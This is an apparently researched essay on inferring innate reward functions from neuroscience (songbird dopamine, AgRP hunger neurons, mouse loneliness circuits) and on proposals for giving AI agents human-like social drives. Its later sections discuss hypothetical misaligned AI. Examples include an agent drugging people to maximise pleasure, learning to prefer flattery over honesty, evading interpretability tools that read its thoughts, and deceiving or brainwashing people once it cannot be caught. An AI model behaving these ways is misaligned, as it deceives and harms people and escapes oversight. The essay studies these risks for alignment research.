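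When the birds weren't singing, the same neurons responded no differently to recordings of distorted and clean songs. The value of a sound therefore depended on what the bird was trying to do and on a memory that an observer can't see, so in Byrnes's terms this reward isn't behaviourist. According to Asterisk, the error signals are sharp when a bird practises alone but weaken when it sings to a mate. A specification based only on solitary birds would omit the effect of company.

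We still don't know how the brain computes the match. In *Songbird Ventral Pallidum Sends Diverse Performance Error Signals to Dopaminergic Midbrain*, Chen, Puzerey and colleagues (2019) traced error signals one step back, to a region that receives input from both auditory areas and the song system. *Correctness is its own reward*, a theoretical paper from 2025, still addresses how a bird could construct such an internal reward function.

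### Hunger

The psychologist Clark Hull proposed in *Principles of Behavior* (1943) that a bodily need creates an unpleasant drive, and that animals learn to repeat whatever reduces it. Whereas performing an act uses up the drive in Lorenz's energy model, in Hull's theory the drive falls because the animal has met the need, so hunger should fade as food reaches the body. Sheffield and Roby reported behavioural evidence in 1950 that this was incomplete, since hungry rats would learn to get saccharin, which tastes sweet but provides no energy.

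By 2015, neuroscientists had found a plausible source of the hunger drive in AgRP neurons, a group of cells in the hypothalamus that become active when the body is short of energy. Switching them on makes well-fed mice eat voraciously, and destroying them makes mice stop eating. Most researchers thought these cells monitored hormones and nutrients in the blood, and so expected their activity to decline gradually during a meal. UCSF (2015) reports that Yiming Chen, a graduate student there, expected to build on this model when he began recording the cells. Nobody had recorded them before in a mouse free to behave normally.

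In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) used an optical fibre to measure light from a protein that glows more brightly when the neurons are active. When mice that had fasted overnight received a pellet of chow, the signal began to fall immediately. On average, 96% of the fall happened before the first bite.

| What the mouse encountered | Change in AgRP signal, fasted mice | Change in AgRP signal, fed mice |
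|---|---|---|
| Rubber stopper | +5% | not reported |
| Chow | −37% | −5% |
| Peanut butter | −54% | −24% |
| Peanut butter it could see and smell but not reach | −39% | not reported |
| Smell of hidden peanut butter | −12% | not reported |

The first three rows show the change after about five minutes, the fourth after two minutes and the last after one. The neurons became less active but did not stop firing. The response depended on how hungry the mouse was, how appealing the food was and whether the mouse could get it. The effect of the smell alone disappeared within eight minutes. When Chen and colleagues took the chow away after two minutes, the signal rose again, but more than ten times more slowly than it had fallen.

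The older model was incomplete rather than wrong. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking*, which reports separate recordings from individual cells, found slow changes that fit the body's energy needs as well as fast responses to food and cues for food. Chen and colleagues suggest that the signal anticipates what a meal will do to the body. We could update the specification like this:

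```
OLD      hunger = shortage of energy
NEW      hunger = shortage of energy
                  − relief expected from food within reach
         IF the food disappears: hunger slowly returns
```

If hunger fades when a mouse finds food, it isn't clear why the mouse then eats. Chen and colleagues considered whether some AgRP neurons might become more active during meals, but the total signal fell so far that any such group would have to be small. They also suggested that mice learn from experience that hunger comes back if they don't eat.

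That explanation requires hunger to be unpleasant, and *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (Betley and colleagues, 2015) found that it is. Mice avoided activation of their AgRP neurons and came to prefer flavours and places paired with lower activity in those neurons. This supports Hull's idea that animals learn what to do from relief, although much of the relief comes from finding food rather than digesting it. *Uncovering the Neurons That Drive Thirst*, from Neuroscience News, describes similar support for his theory from neurons that make thirst unpleasant.

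But relief may not fully explain eating. In a later experiment, published in 2016, Chen and colleagues activated AgRP neurons in mice and stopped when food arrived. The mice still ate a lot. The earlier activity seemed to have made food more rewarding, and this effect lasted after the activity stopped. Even when researchers could control the right cells, they could still disagree about whether hunger works mainly because relief from it is pleasant or because it makes food more attractive.

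It would have been hard to tell from behaviour alone when the relief comes. Suppose a meal removes 10 units of hunger and relief is rewarding. Under the old rule, a mouse gets nothing for finding food and 10 for eating it. Under the new rule, it gets 10 for finding food and nothing more for eating it, but loses the 10 if it doesn't eat. Under both rules, the total is 10 if the mouse finds food and eats it, and 0 if it finds food but doesn't eat. Both rules therefore favour the same choices, apart from the small advantage of an earlier reward. This is the reward-shaping ambiguity from inverse reinforcement learning, and a fibre in the hypothalamus can resolve it because it measures the signal at each moment.

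### Loneliness

Social contact looks like a need of the same kind. Panksepp and Beatty reported in *Social deprivation and play in rats* (1980) that young rats played more after a period of isolation. This rebound suggests that the need for company builds up while an animal is alone and falls once the animal has had enough.

Other explanations also fit the rebound in social interest after isolation. Other animals are less familiar to one that has spent days alone, so its extra interest could be curiosity. An animal from a bare cage might also be more excited by anything. Experimenters can test the second explanation by offering an object instead of a companion, but curiosity about other animals is harder to rule out because the rebound appears only once the animals are back together.

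*A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (2025), from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, identified two groups of neurons in the preoptic part of the mouse hypothalamus. One was active during isolation, and its activity fell quickly when the mouse met another. The second became active during the reunion. Activating the first group made mice seek more contact, while the second promoted social satiety. The paper, as quoted in Asterisk, describes isolation as producing "an aversive state ('loneliness')" that motivates mice to seek company.

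The behavioural theory was therefore right about the general form of the drive. The recordings showed that need and satisfaction have separate signals, and that the need is present while the mouse is alone. Curiosity about a newcomer is a poor explanation for a need that is present before any newcomer arrives. Watching the mice couldn't have shown how many signals there were, because a single need that rises and falls would have produced much the same rebound as two groups of cells.

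Behavioural experiments were still necessary to show what satisfies the need, because recording the cells without varying the type of contact would not have revealed it. Mice that could see, hear and smell others through a perforated divider, but not touch them, still showed a rebound afterwards. Isolated mice also preferred a tunnel lined with soft cloth to a bare one. Like Harlow's work with cloth mothers, this suggests that touch is an important part of the trigger.

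Byrnes guessed that his signal for "thinking of a conspecific" might come from a cell group in the same general area, the medial preoptic hypothalamus. The result doesn't confirm his guess, because researchers already knew that the area was involved in social behaviour, and the cells active in isolation respond to the lack of company. But the divider experiment suggests that detecting another mouse isn't enough to satisfy the social need, so a complete specification would need a rule for contact as well as the circuit for sympathy and approval.

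Human loneliness may not have the same trigger, because people can feel lonely in a crowd, and a phone call can help someone who has touched nobody for days. The mouse circuit may be the evolutionarily old core of a human drive that also responds to learned concepts, or it may explain only why people like to be held.

### Why behaviour can't determine the wiring

The mathematician Edward Moore showed in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) that some uncertainty about a mechanism is unavoidable. He imagined a machine with a finite number of internal states. An experimenter can press its buttons and watch its outputs but can't open it. Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment, some other machine would have given the same results.

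Suppose you press a button 1,000 times, a light comes on at every second press, and you conclude that the pattern will always continue. A machine that follows this pattern for 1,000 presses and then stops would have produced the same results.

A limit on the machine's complexity makes the problem easier. If two machines have at most n states each and start in known states, any difference in their behaviour will appear within 2n − 1 inputs, or 19 presses for ten states. The machine that stops after 1,000 presses needs many more than ten states, so someone who knew the limit could have ruled it out. Assumptions about what genes can build similarly make it easier to infer drives from behaviour.

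Behavioural tests cannot distinguish between machines that always behave alike. A light that keeps switching on and off could be controlled by a machine that alternates between two states, "off" and "on", or by one that cycles through four, "off", "on", "off" and "on". At best, an experimenter can find the simplest machine that produces the behaviour, and evolution may not have built the simplest one.

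In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder showed that different neural circuits can produce nearly the same activity. They studied a small circuit that produces a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, in which three types of cell fire in a regular order. They simulated 20.25 million versions of it, combining 150 sets of cells with 135,000 sets of connection strengths. About 450,000 versions, or just over 2%, produced a rhythm within the range measured in real animals. Some of these behaved almost identically even though a connection that was strong in one was weak in another.

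Measuring the rhythm eliminated nearly 98% of the candidates but still left hundreds of thousands. These are equivalent for someone who wants to know only what the circuit does, but they may stop being equivalent when conditions change. Later experiments in Marder's laboratory found that circuits with similar rhythms at normal temperatures broke down in different ways when the researchers warmed them. Similarly, a functional specification that is accurate in ordinary conditions could fail to predict the effects of a drug, a disease or extreme stress.

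### Why complete data may not be enough

If behaviour can't determine the wiring, an alternative is to start with the wiring and work up to behaviour. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this approach on a chip that people already understood, using a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and games consoles. They knew all its connections and could record all 3,510 of its transistors while it ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

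Jonas and Kording then analysed the chip as if it were a brain. They disabled one transistor at a time and found that some were needed for only one of the games. Each of these contributes to a simple operation that one game's program may happen to need when the others don't, but a researcher who didn't know about computers might have called one a "*Donkey Kong* transistor". They also looked at how transistors' activity varied with the brightness of the picture and with the activity of other transistors. They found many patterns, but these didn't show how the chip fetches instructions, stores numbers and does arithmetic.

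Research on hunger had a similar problem. Recordings of AgRP neurons by Chen and colleagues cast doubt on the idea that these cells drive each bite, which earlier experiments that activated or destroyed them had seemed to support.

The microprocessor study is better evidence of the limits of common methods of analysis than of the limits of complete data. Engineers have used the same chip's wiring diagram to work out what many of its parts do, because they know what a processor has to do. A brain may be easier or harder to analyse than a chip, but the roundworm *C. elegans* presents the same difficulty. Researchers published a nearly complete wiring diagram of its 302 neurons in 1986, and decades later they still need recordings and behavioural experiments to explain what the worm does.

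### Recording the reward signal

Researchers can record the signals that seem to carry reward and work out what affects them. This is a middle course between relying on behaviour and mapping every connection, because it requires knowing only roughly where to look.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) assesses several ways neuroscience might make AI safer. One is to infer the brain's reward functions and loss functions, which measure the errors a learner tries to reduce. Researchers would combine inverse reinforcement learning with comparisons between species and with artificial neural networks trained on candidate tasks. Mineault and colleagues describe many of the proposals they review as "embryonic". They think detailed whole-brain simulations are many years away and very inefficient, but warn that working only at Marr's higher levels could miss important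 details. They recommend connecting the levels with data that researchers can collect at scale.

Gadagkar's experiment used adult birds and artificial errors. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, measured dopamine in Area X in six young zebra finches as they learned to sing normally, from about 61 to 100 days of age. They followed 25 syllables and compared each attempt with the bird's eventual adult version. Dopamine rose after attempts that were closer to that version than the last 11 attempts had been in 24 of the syllables, and fell after attempts that were further away in all 25.

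The researchers then tried to infer the birds' goal without using the adult song. In each block of 150 attempts, they identified the change in sound most closely associated with higher dopamine. Over the next 600 attempts that day, the song tended to move in that direction. This is roughly what someone inferring a reward function would want to do. The researchers didn't have to decide in advance what counted as a better song, because they could use the dopamine signal to identify which changes were better for the bird.

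Dopamine probably helped cause these changes. The correlation alone doesn't prove this, since something else could have affected both, but Kasdin and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which activating the dopamine connections when adults sang a syllable at a higher pitch led them to raise its pitch.

The same method could help with social drives. Researchers could record dopamine while young mice meet others, then see whether the mice later seek more of the kinds of contact that came with a stronger signal. This would need more care than with birdsong, because the birds' signal comes from a pathway devoted to singing, whereas a mouse meeting a companion might also be warm, frightened or curious. There may also be more than one reward signal. Fruit flies, according to Asterisk, have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which respond to different combinations of features and connect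 to different parts of the fly's learning centre. A recording from one pathway could reveal one drive accurately but miss the others.

*Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger* (Tomova, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used brain scans because researchers can't routinely put optical fibres into people's brains. After 40 volunteers spent ten hours alone, a midbrain region rich in dopamine neurons responded more strongly to pictures of people socialising. After they spent ten hours without food, it responded more strongly to pictures of food. This supports the comparison between loneliness and hunger, but a scan combines the activity of many cells and can't show exactly what a dopamine neuron signals. It also can't show whether the volunteers wanted touch, conversation or approval.

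### Whether to wait for a map

Marblestone, a co-author of *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, doubts that piecemeal experiments will be enough. In his Asterisk essay, he argues that testing and refining theories like Byrnes's without a more unified map of the brain would be "something of a fishing expedition". He wants large brain-mapping projects and new research groups, and expects even these to take more than a few years to produce results. With such maps, researchers could compare the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts.

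Byrnes also wants more mapping. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he suggests that a complete connectome, a map of all the connections between neurons, could speed up the work of studying hundreds of small cell groups one by one. He thinks a mouse connectome is possible within years rather than decades, and that even a human one might arrive before AGI if someone pays for it. But he doesn't think theorists should wait for these maps, because they can already look at behaviours that seem innate, such as rodents' grooming, attacks, submission and play, and work out what signals might drive them.

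In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues argue that careful study of behaviour has to come first. They point out that showing some neurons are necessary or sufficient for a behaviour doesn't explain what those neurons compute. Without a good description of the behaviour and the problem it solves, researchers may not recognise the computation when they record it.

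The birdsong case supports Krakauer and colleagues' view. Without Konishi's idea of a template, a brief dip in a dopamine neuron's firing after a burst of noise might have looked like a reaction to an unpleasant sound. But 51 years passed between Konishi's paper and the discovery of the error signal, and for part of that time researchers were looking in the wrong place. Their search was close to what Marblestone means by a fishing expedition, and a better map might have shortened it. The hunger case is harder to fit to either view. The behavioural theory was wrong about timing, and researchers corrected it using a new way to record known cells rather than a map of their connections.

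Byrnes's circuit would probably be harder to find than the one for birdsong, because nobody knows of a brain region devoted to sympathy or approval. A detailed map of the brain would help most here, by narrowing the search. By 2025, the largest piece of mouse brain researchers had mapped in fine detail was about a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, roughly 1/500 of the whole brain, and it didn't include the hypothalamus.

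Byrnes has suggested a search that needs only a partial map of the brain's circuits. Researchers would find one of the innate detectors for other members of the species, such as a face detector in the brainstem, then trace its outputs and check each target for cells that signal the presence of another animal. On his theory, those cells should respond to a companion's voice, smell or touch as well as its face, and to learned cues when no companion is there. If researchers checked all the targets and found separate reactions to faces, voices and smells but no common signal, Byrnes would have to revise the first line of his pseudocode.

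## How much detail a builder of artificial agents needs

If the brain turned out to have no common signal for a person, Byrnes would have to revise his theory, but a programmer could still give an artificial agent such a signal by combining a face detector and a voice detector in one line of code.

A builder can test whether a detail matters by imagining two identical learners, given specifications that differ only in that detail, and asking whether they would ever come to want different things. By this test, the builder can ignore which cells carry a signal and whether they use dopamine or another transmitter. The builder can also ignore some differences in the reward itself, such as joy at reunion that equal distress at parting cancels out, provided the agent learns well enough for the two to cancel.

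Other details take little code but have large effects, like the sign of AlphaZero's reward. For human-like social drives, these include what counts as a person, how sympathy balances against approval, when the agent stops learning from reward, and how reward spreads to situations it only imagines.

### Which drives to copy

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes sorts possible innate drives by why a builder might include them. An agent may need some, such as curiosity, to become intelligent at all. Others, such as kindness to friends, are part of being human but not of being intelligent. A programmer could also invent drives that no animal has, such as one to predict stock prices correctly.

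In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says he would copy Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward but leave out the two rewards that apply to enemies. In the earlier pseudocode, this means fixing the sign as positive for everyone. He thinks sympathy for the victims and ordinary planning would be enough for an AI without spite to stand up to bullies.

Byrnes sees a harder problem in how the circuit reads feelings. The circuit uses concepts that the agent learned from its own emotions, so an agent that has never felt spite might misread people who feel it. He suggests giving the agent very weak spite, perhaps only during training, or finding some other way to read emotions.

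He also sees no use for loneliness, play, lust or the wish to be feared. He would leave out love too, because he thinks it works on much the same engineering principles as the two rewards he would keep. His position on the drive to think about and interact with people is less clear. He lists it among the drives he has no use for, but later recommends making it rewarding for an AI to pay attention to people.

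### Three ingredients

Byrnes breaks the construction into three parts. The agent needs concepts of human emotions, labelled so that code outside the learned model can read them. It has to use those concepts when it notices or thinks about people. The resulting thoughts then have to trigger the rewards.

He considers three ways to get the labelled concepts:

- Give the AI human-like emotions and let a predictor find the matching concepts, as he thinks the brain does.
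- Let the AI watch people, for example on YouTube, until it has learned to predict their emotions, then have programmers find and label the concepts it has formed.
- Write the concepts by hand.

He suspects that writing them by hand makes little sense. Listing emotions is easy, but the agent would still have to learn how each one relates to sights, sounds and situations. He leans towards having programmers find the concepts. All three methods would benefit from a detailed model of human emotions, which nobody has.

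Labels can also stop working. *In highly contingent defense of interpretability in the loop* discusses systems that learn to evade whatever is reading their thoughts. Such a system would still understand people's feelings, but in a form the labels no longer covered, so this understanding would stop affecting what it wanted. The post holds that the link between understanding feelings and caring about them often fails in people too.

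For the other two parts, Byrnes can't think of an alternative to imitating the brain with something like his circuit. Watching videos could produce Sympathy Reward, but Approval Reward would need live conversation, because nobody in a video is thinking about the agent. For example, someone might set the agent a problem and say "great!" when it finds the answer.

### Whom the agent cares about

An agent with a perfect sympathy circuit could still be indifferent to humans if they didn't trigger it, just as most people feel nothing for bacteria. An agent could also care about too many things. If it worried about the welfare of teddy bears, it might spend resources on them that people needed.

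Human detectors don't by themselves determine which creatures people care about. They reliably respond to relatives and ignore bacteria, but people and cultures differ about flies. Someone who regards bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading a blog post, or because their friends do. Byrnes also thinks we are always deciding, mostly unconsciously, whether to empathise with someone or shut them out, and that we tend towards whichever feels better. If so, which creatures an agent cares about also depends on all its other drives.

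A builder has options that evolution didn't. Byrnes expects ordinary machine learning to supply good detectors for faces and speech, and a video classifier could even determine whose approval the agent wants. He is inclined to tune the detectors only to people and let animals benefit indirectly from people's concern for them. He says that people mostly want animals treated well when it requires no sacrifice. This would do little to protect farm animals, because treating them well does require some sacrifice.

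An AI may also meet most people through text, which has no face or voice to detect. Its concern for them would then depend entirely on a learned predictor, which might respond just as strongly to a character in a novel.

### Balancing sympathy against approval

Sympathy Reward makes an agent want people to feel pleasure, whether or not they have asked for it. Byrnes worries that a powerful AI with this reward alone would strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. It might also replace us with "hedonium", matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

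In people, he thinks Approval Reward pushes the other way, because it leads to pride, respect for other people's preferences and a wish to follow norms. The two have to be in the right proportion. Suppose an agent's reward is

w × (people's pleasure) + (their approval, real or imagined),

where w is the strength of sympathy. Leaving people alone gives them a pleasure of 1 and earns an approval of 1. Drugging them gives them a pleasure of 10 but earns −5.

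| Strength of sympathy (w) | Leave people alone | Drug them (pleasure 10) | Use a stronger drug (pleasure 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | −4.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 45 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 95 |

With w at 0.5, the agent leaves people alone until it invents the stronger drug. So a value that is safe for a weak agent can be disastrous for a strong one. If the agent could also persuade people to approve of the drug, even a w of 0.05 would be too high.

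Byrnes argues that some strength of sympathy must work. Sympathy that is strong enough overwhelms everything else and sympathy that is weak enough does nothing, so there should be a range in between where it matters without taking over. He says he doesn't know where that range is. Judging by the table, it may also move as the agent becomes more capable.

He considers a slower version of the same failure, in which an AI that respects social norms gradually shifts them until people accept hedonium. He hopes that an AI proud of respecting people would notice the pattern and object. That would require pride to work differently from approval, which in this example simply adds to the other rewards.

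His circuit has no separate control for the balance, since one rule produces both rewards. A builder could adjust the balance by changing how strongly different encounters arouse the agent, or by writing a separate rule for each reward. The mix of videos and live conversation in training would also affect the balance, perhaps unintentionally.

### When learning from reward stops

Suppose a predictor is learning which answers please people, and honest answers receive an average of 0.7 in praise while flattering ones receive 0.9. If the predictor keeps learning, it will eventually learn this difference, and the agent will come to prefer flattery.

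Stopping the learning early might preserve a preference for honesty, but only if the agent learned to be honest before it learned to seem honest. Byrnes doubts it would happen in this order, because seeming honest predicts people's reactions better than being honest does. Stopping early also causes trouble later, because the agent goes on learning about the world and its old reactions may no longer apply to the right things. For example, a predictor that stopped learning before anyone had made a digital copy of a person would have no sensible reaction to one.

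Byrnes calls this the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". A gosling avoids it because its mother changes little while it needs her. He used to associate stopping learning early with a less ruthless AI, but now thinks that by itself this produces phobias and risk aversion rather than kindness. If he has to choose, he mostly favours continued learning, as in people, and hopes that the AI would use foresight to protect its existing values.

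### How reward spreads to imagined situations

An agent that wants only real approval has no reason to be honest once it is clever enough never to get caught, and it might even brainwash people into admiring it. The third helper described earlier, which is rewarded by an imaginary audience, would behave better in private, and it could not brainwash that audience. Byrnes points out that people, too, care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character.

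The imaginary audience approves of different things depending on how the agent came to have that audience. Byrnes describes two routes by which a man called Bob could become proud of knowing about wine. On the "person-first" route, Bob's friends admire wine experts, so he wants to be one. On the "desire-first" route, Bob loves wine, so he comes to admire other people who love it, and then feels proud of being someone they would admire.

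For an AI, the person-first route probably leads to a conventional wish for status, because the only thing its rewards have in common is somebody's approval. Byrnes prefers the desire-first route. He would make confusion unpleasant and understanding enjoyable, and hopes that the agent would then come to take pride in being truthful with people. He bases this partly on his own temperament and admits that he is still unclear about some of the mechanism.

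He is also unsure whether pride can last without real people to maintain it. People often deteriorate in isolation or when they have unchecked power over others. He concludes that some virtuous motives could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in the right set-up.

### How accurate the copy has to be

In an online discussion, Byrnes imagined ranking every innate reaction by its importance to human social emotions. He left open the possibility that the top two or three would be enough to reproduce the main patterns, and that the other 500 would add only subtle details. He doubts that a single simple theory covers everything, partly because he thinks eye contact and disgust have their own circuits.

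The case for greater accuracy is that a very powerful agent lacks the checks that restrain people. When someone's sympathy is a little overbearing, friends complain, and that person can only do so much anyway. A very powerful agent also has far more options, so it is more likely to find one that scores well on the reward function but horrifies the people who wrote that function.

These views are compatible. Two or three drives might produce an agent that behaves like a person among people, but their settings would need to be more precise as the agent grew more powerful. Getting the strength of sympathy wrong is probably more dangerous than leaving out a taste for gossip. Omissions could still matter if one AI came to shape the whole future. Byrnes accepts that anything missing from its values, perhaps including laughter and love, might then disappear for good.

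### Why an exact copy might not transfer

Even a perfect copy of the human reward function would run in unfamiliar conditions in an artificial agent. Human drives have always operated in human bodies, in human cultures and at human speed, among people who are roughly equal in power because anyone can be caught, shamed or outnumbered. At the end of 2025, Byrnes named this difference in conditions as probably his biggest concern about copying human social instincts. Those instincts may have the effects we want only under human conditions, and the agent might need those conditions for as long as it runs, not just while it is growing up.

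The body matters because, in his circuit, an agent learns the concept of feeling bad from its own experience of feeling bad. An AI with no stomach or heartbeat would learn different concepts, and might read human feelings poorly as a result.

Thinking speed affects how much an agent learns from real reactions and how much from imagined ones. Suppose a person has 50 real conversations a day and imagines an audience 10,000 times, the figure Byrnes guessed for some people. That person gets one real reaction for every 200 imagined ones. An agent that thought 100 times as fast but talked to the same number of people would get one for every 20,000. If real encounters keep the imagined audience realistic, the agent's imagined audience could drift far from what people actually think.

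The argument from human kindness is therefore weaker than it looks, because kind people are evidence only that human drives can produce kindness in a human life. The closest human comparison to a dominant AI is a ruler with unchecked power. Such rulers have a poor record, although Byrnes mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades, as someone who stayed fairly sane and humble.

### Testing drives by building them

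Researchers can test a proposed drive by giving it to a simulated agent and watching what develops, as the study of artificial fish did with curiosity. The test works only if the agent isn't copying the behaviour. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *What a virtual zebrafish can teach us about autonomous AI*, earlier researchers trained a virtual rodent to mimic movements tracked from videos of real ones. Because it was trained to match them, a close match is not evidence of what rodents want. The university's virtual zebrafish instead has a built-in drive to explore.

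For social drives, a good test would put rival specifications into the same learner and the same world. One agent might have Byrnes's circuit, another Millidge's overlap between self and other, and a third a simple dislike of the sound of distress. Researchers could raise each agent only with agents of another type, then see which strangers it helps. The agent that dislikes the sound of distress should help strangers of both types equally, but rats raised this way did not.

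Researchers could then vary one setting at a time. If Byrnes's explanation of human differences is right, halving the agent's arousal should shift it from sympathy towards a wish for approval. He plans to look for similar patterns in research on personality.

Nobody seems to have run this full comparison, but several projects have tested parts of it. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, built agents whose only goal was to keep their own internal state healthy. Some could observe a partner's state, while others had their own state coupled to it, so that they shared some of the partner's distress. In three simple environments, agents helped only when their states were coupled. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) reported the same pattern in earlier simulations.

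This clearly shows that knowing about another agent's need doesn't create a wish to meet it. The result also nearly follows from the reward function, since an agent that cares only about its own state gains nothing by helping. In the later work, agents also learned to infer a partner's hidden state from its outward displays of emotion, using their knowledge of how their own states produced such displays, much as Byrnes thinks people do. The method assumes that the two agents have similar bodies, which an AI and a person do not.

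In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) let evolution find the reward, using two games for five players. In one, each apple is worth 1, but apples stop growing unless someone leaves the orchard to clean up waste, which earns nothing. In the other, apples grow back more slowly if players pick too many. Each agent received its own apples plus a bonus from a tiny neural network, whose inputs were all the players' recent or expected rewards. Evolution adjusted the network while the agents learned to play.

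Evolutionary theory predicts that altruistic rewards will not spread if agents meet at random, because selfish agents exploit generous ones. Wang and colleagues therefore either matched cooperative agents with each other, or gave all five players the same reward network and selected networks by the group's total score. Rewards that supported cooperation could evolve under these conditions.

The evolved rewards took other players' rewards directly as input, so the agents never had to solve the symbol grounding problem. The experiment therefore helps show when evolution favours concern for others, but not how a brain could implement it. Byrnes has raised another difficulty with evolving rewards for an AI, which is that agents that evolved together might care about one another but not about people. A critic replied that the agents' concern should extend to people if the simulation contained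 realistic humans, but nobody has tested this on an advanced system.

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé instead built genetic relatedness into the reward. Their agents had "genes" and earned reward when others with the same genes did well. In simulated prisoner's dilemmas, where each player gains by betraying the other, the agents' behaviour fitted Hamilton's rule. But a reward that counts relatives' success should produce roughly that result, so the match is weak evidence that people or animals have such a reward.

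Good results for the group can also hide odd behaviour by individual agents. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a review, describes a 2020 experiment by McKee and colleagues in which groups of altruistic agents earned fairly high rewards, but some agents seemed to become lazy and others very specialised. The review adds that social rewards are hard to balance against ordinary ones. It also says that the same reward may produce cooperation in one task and not in another, which makes success in a single game weak evidence that a specification works.

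The project closest to Byrnes's programme is aintelope, which volunteers from Hamburg started in 2022. *Brain-like AGI project aintelope* announced a toy world, a simple learning agent and a list of more than 60 candidate instincts. The team hoped to show that a few of these instincts were enough to produce prosocial behaviour, which would have been direct evidence on how many drives a builder needs. *aintelope project update*, which covers 2023, describes work on the software and on agents with several instincts, but no test of whether a few instincts are enough.

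Roland Pihlakas, who joined the team in 2023, later built a set of tests with some funding through aintelope. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) describes the tests, which put agents in a small grid world. In one test, they had to eat neither too little nor too much. In another, two agents shared a food source that only one could use at a time, and each scored points for letting the other eat. The layout changed between training and testing.

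| Agent | Eating the right amount | Sharing food |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | −90.75 | −87.45 |
| Best standard learning method | −90.68 | −81.79 |
| GPT-4o mini, a small language model (one trial) | −92.75 | 11.35 |
| Hand-written rules | 8.20 | 41.50 |

The standard learners did barely better than chance, even after about a million training steps. With a fixed layout, the best of them reached −3.64 on sharing, far below the hand-written rules. The scoring already rewarded sharing, so the learners failed for some reason other than a missing reward. Similarly, if an agent with Byrnes's circuit never helped anyone, the fault might lie in its learning algorithm rather than the circuit.

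Success would also be ambiguous, because researchers can make many specifications fit by adjusting enough settings. Predicting patterns not used in the tuning would be more convincing. Even then, as with the artificial fish, a match would not prove that real animals or people have the drive.

Pihlakas also saw agents do well in 95% of trials and fail badly in the other 5%, so average behaviour that looks human could hide rare but serious failures. A builder would want to know whether those failures become more common as an agent gains power over other agents. Researchers could make one agent gradually stronger and record when it stops being kind, but no simulated agent so far has been able to outwit the people running the test.
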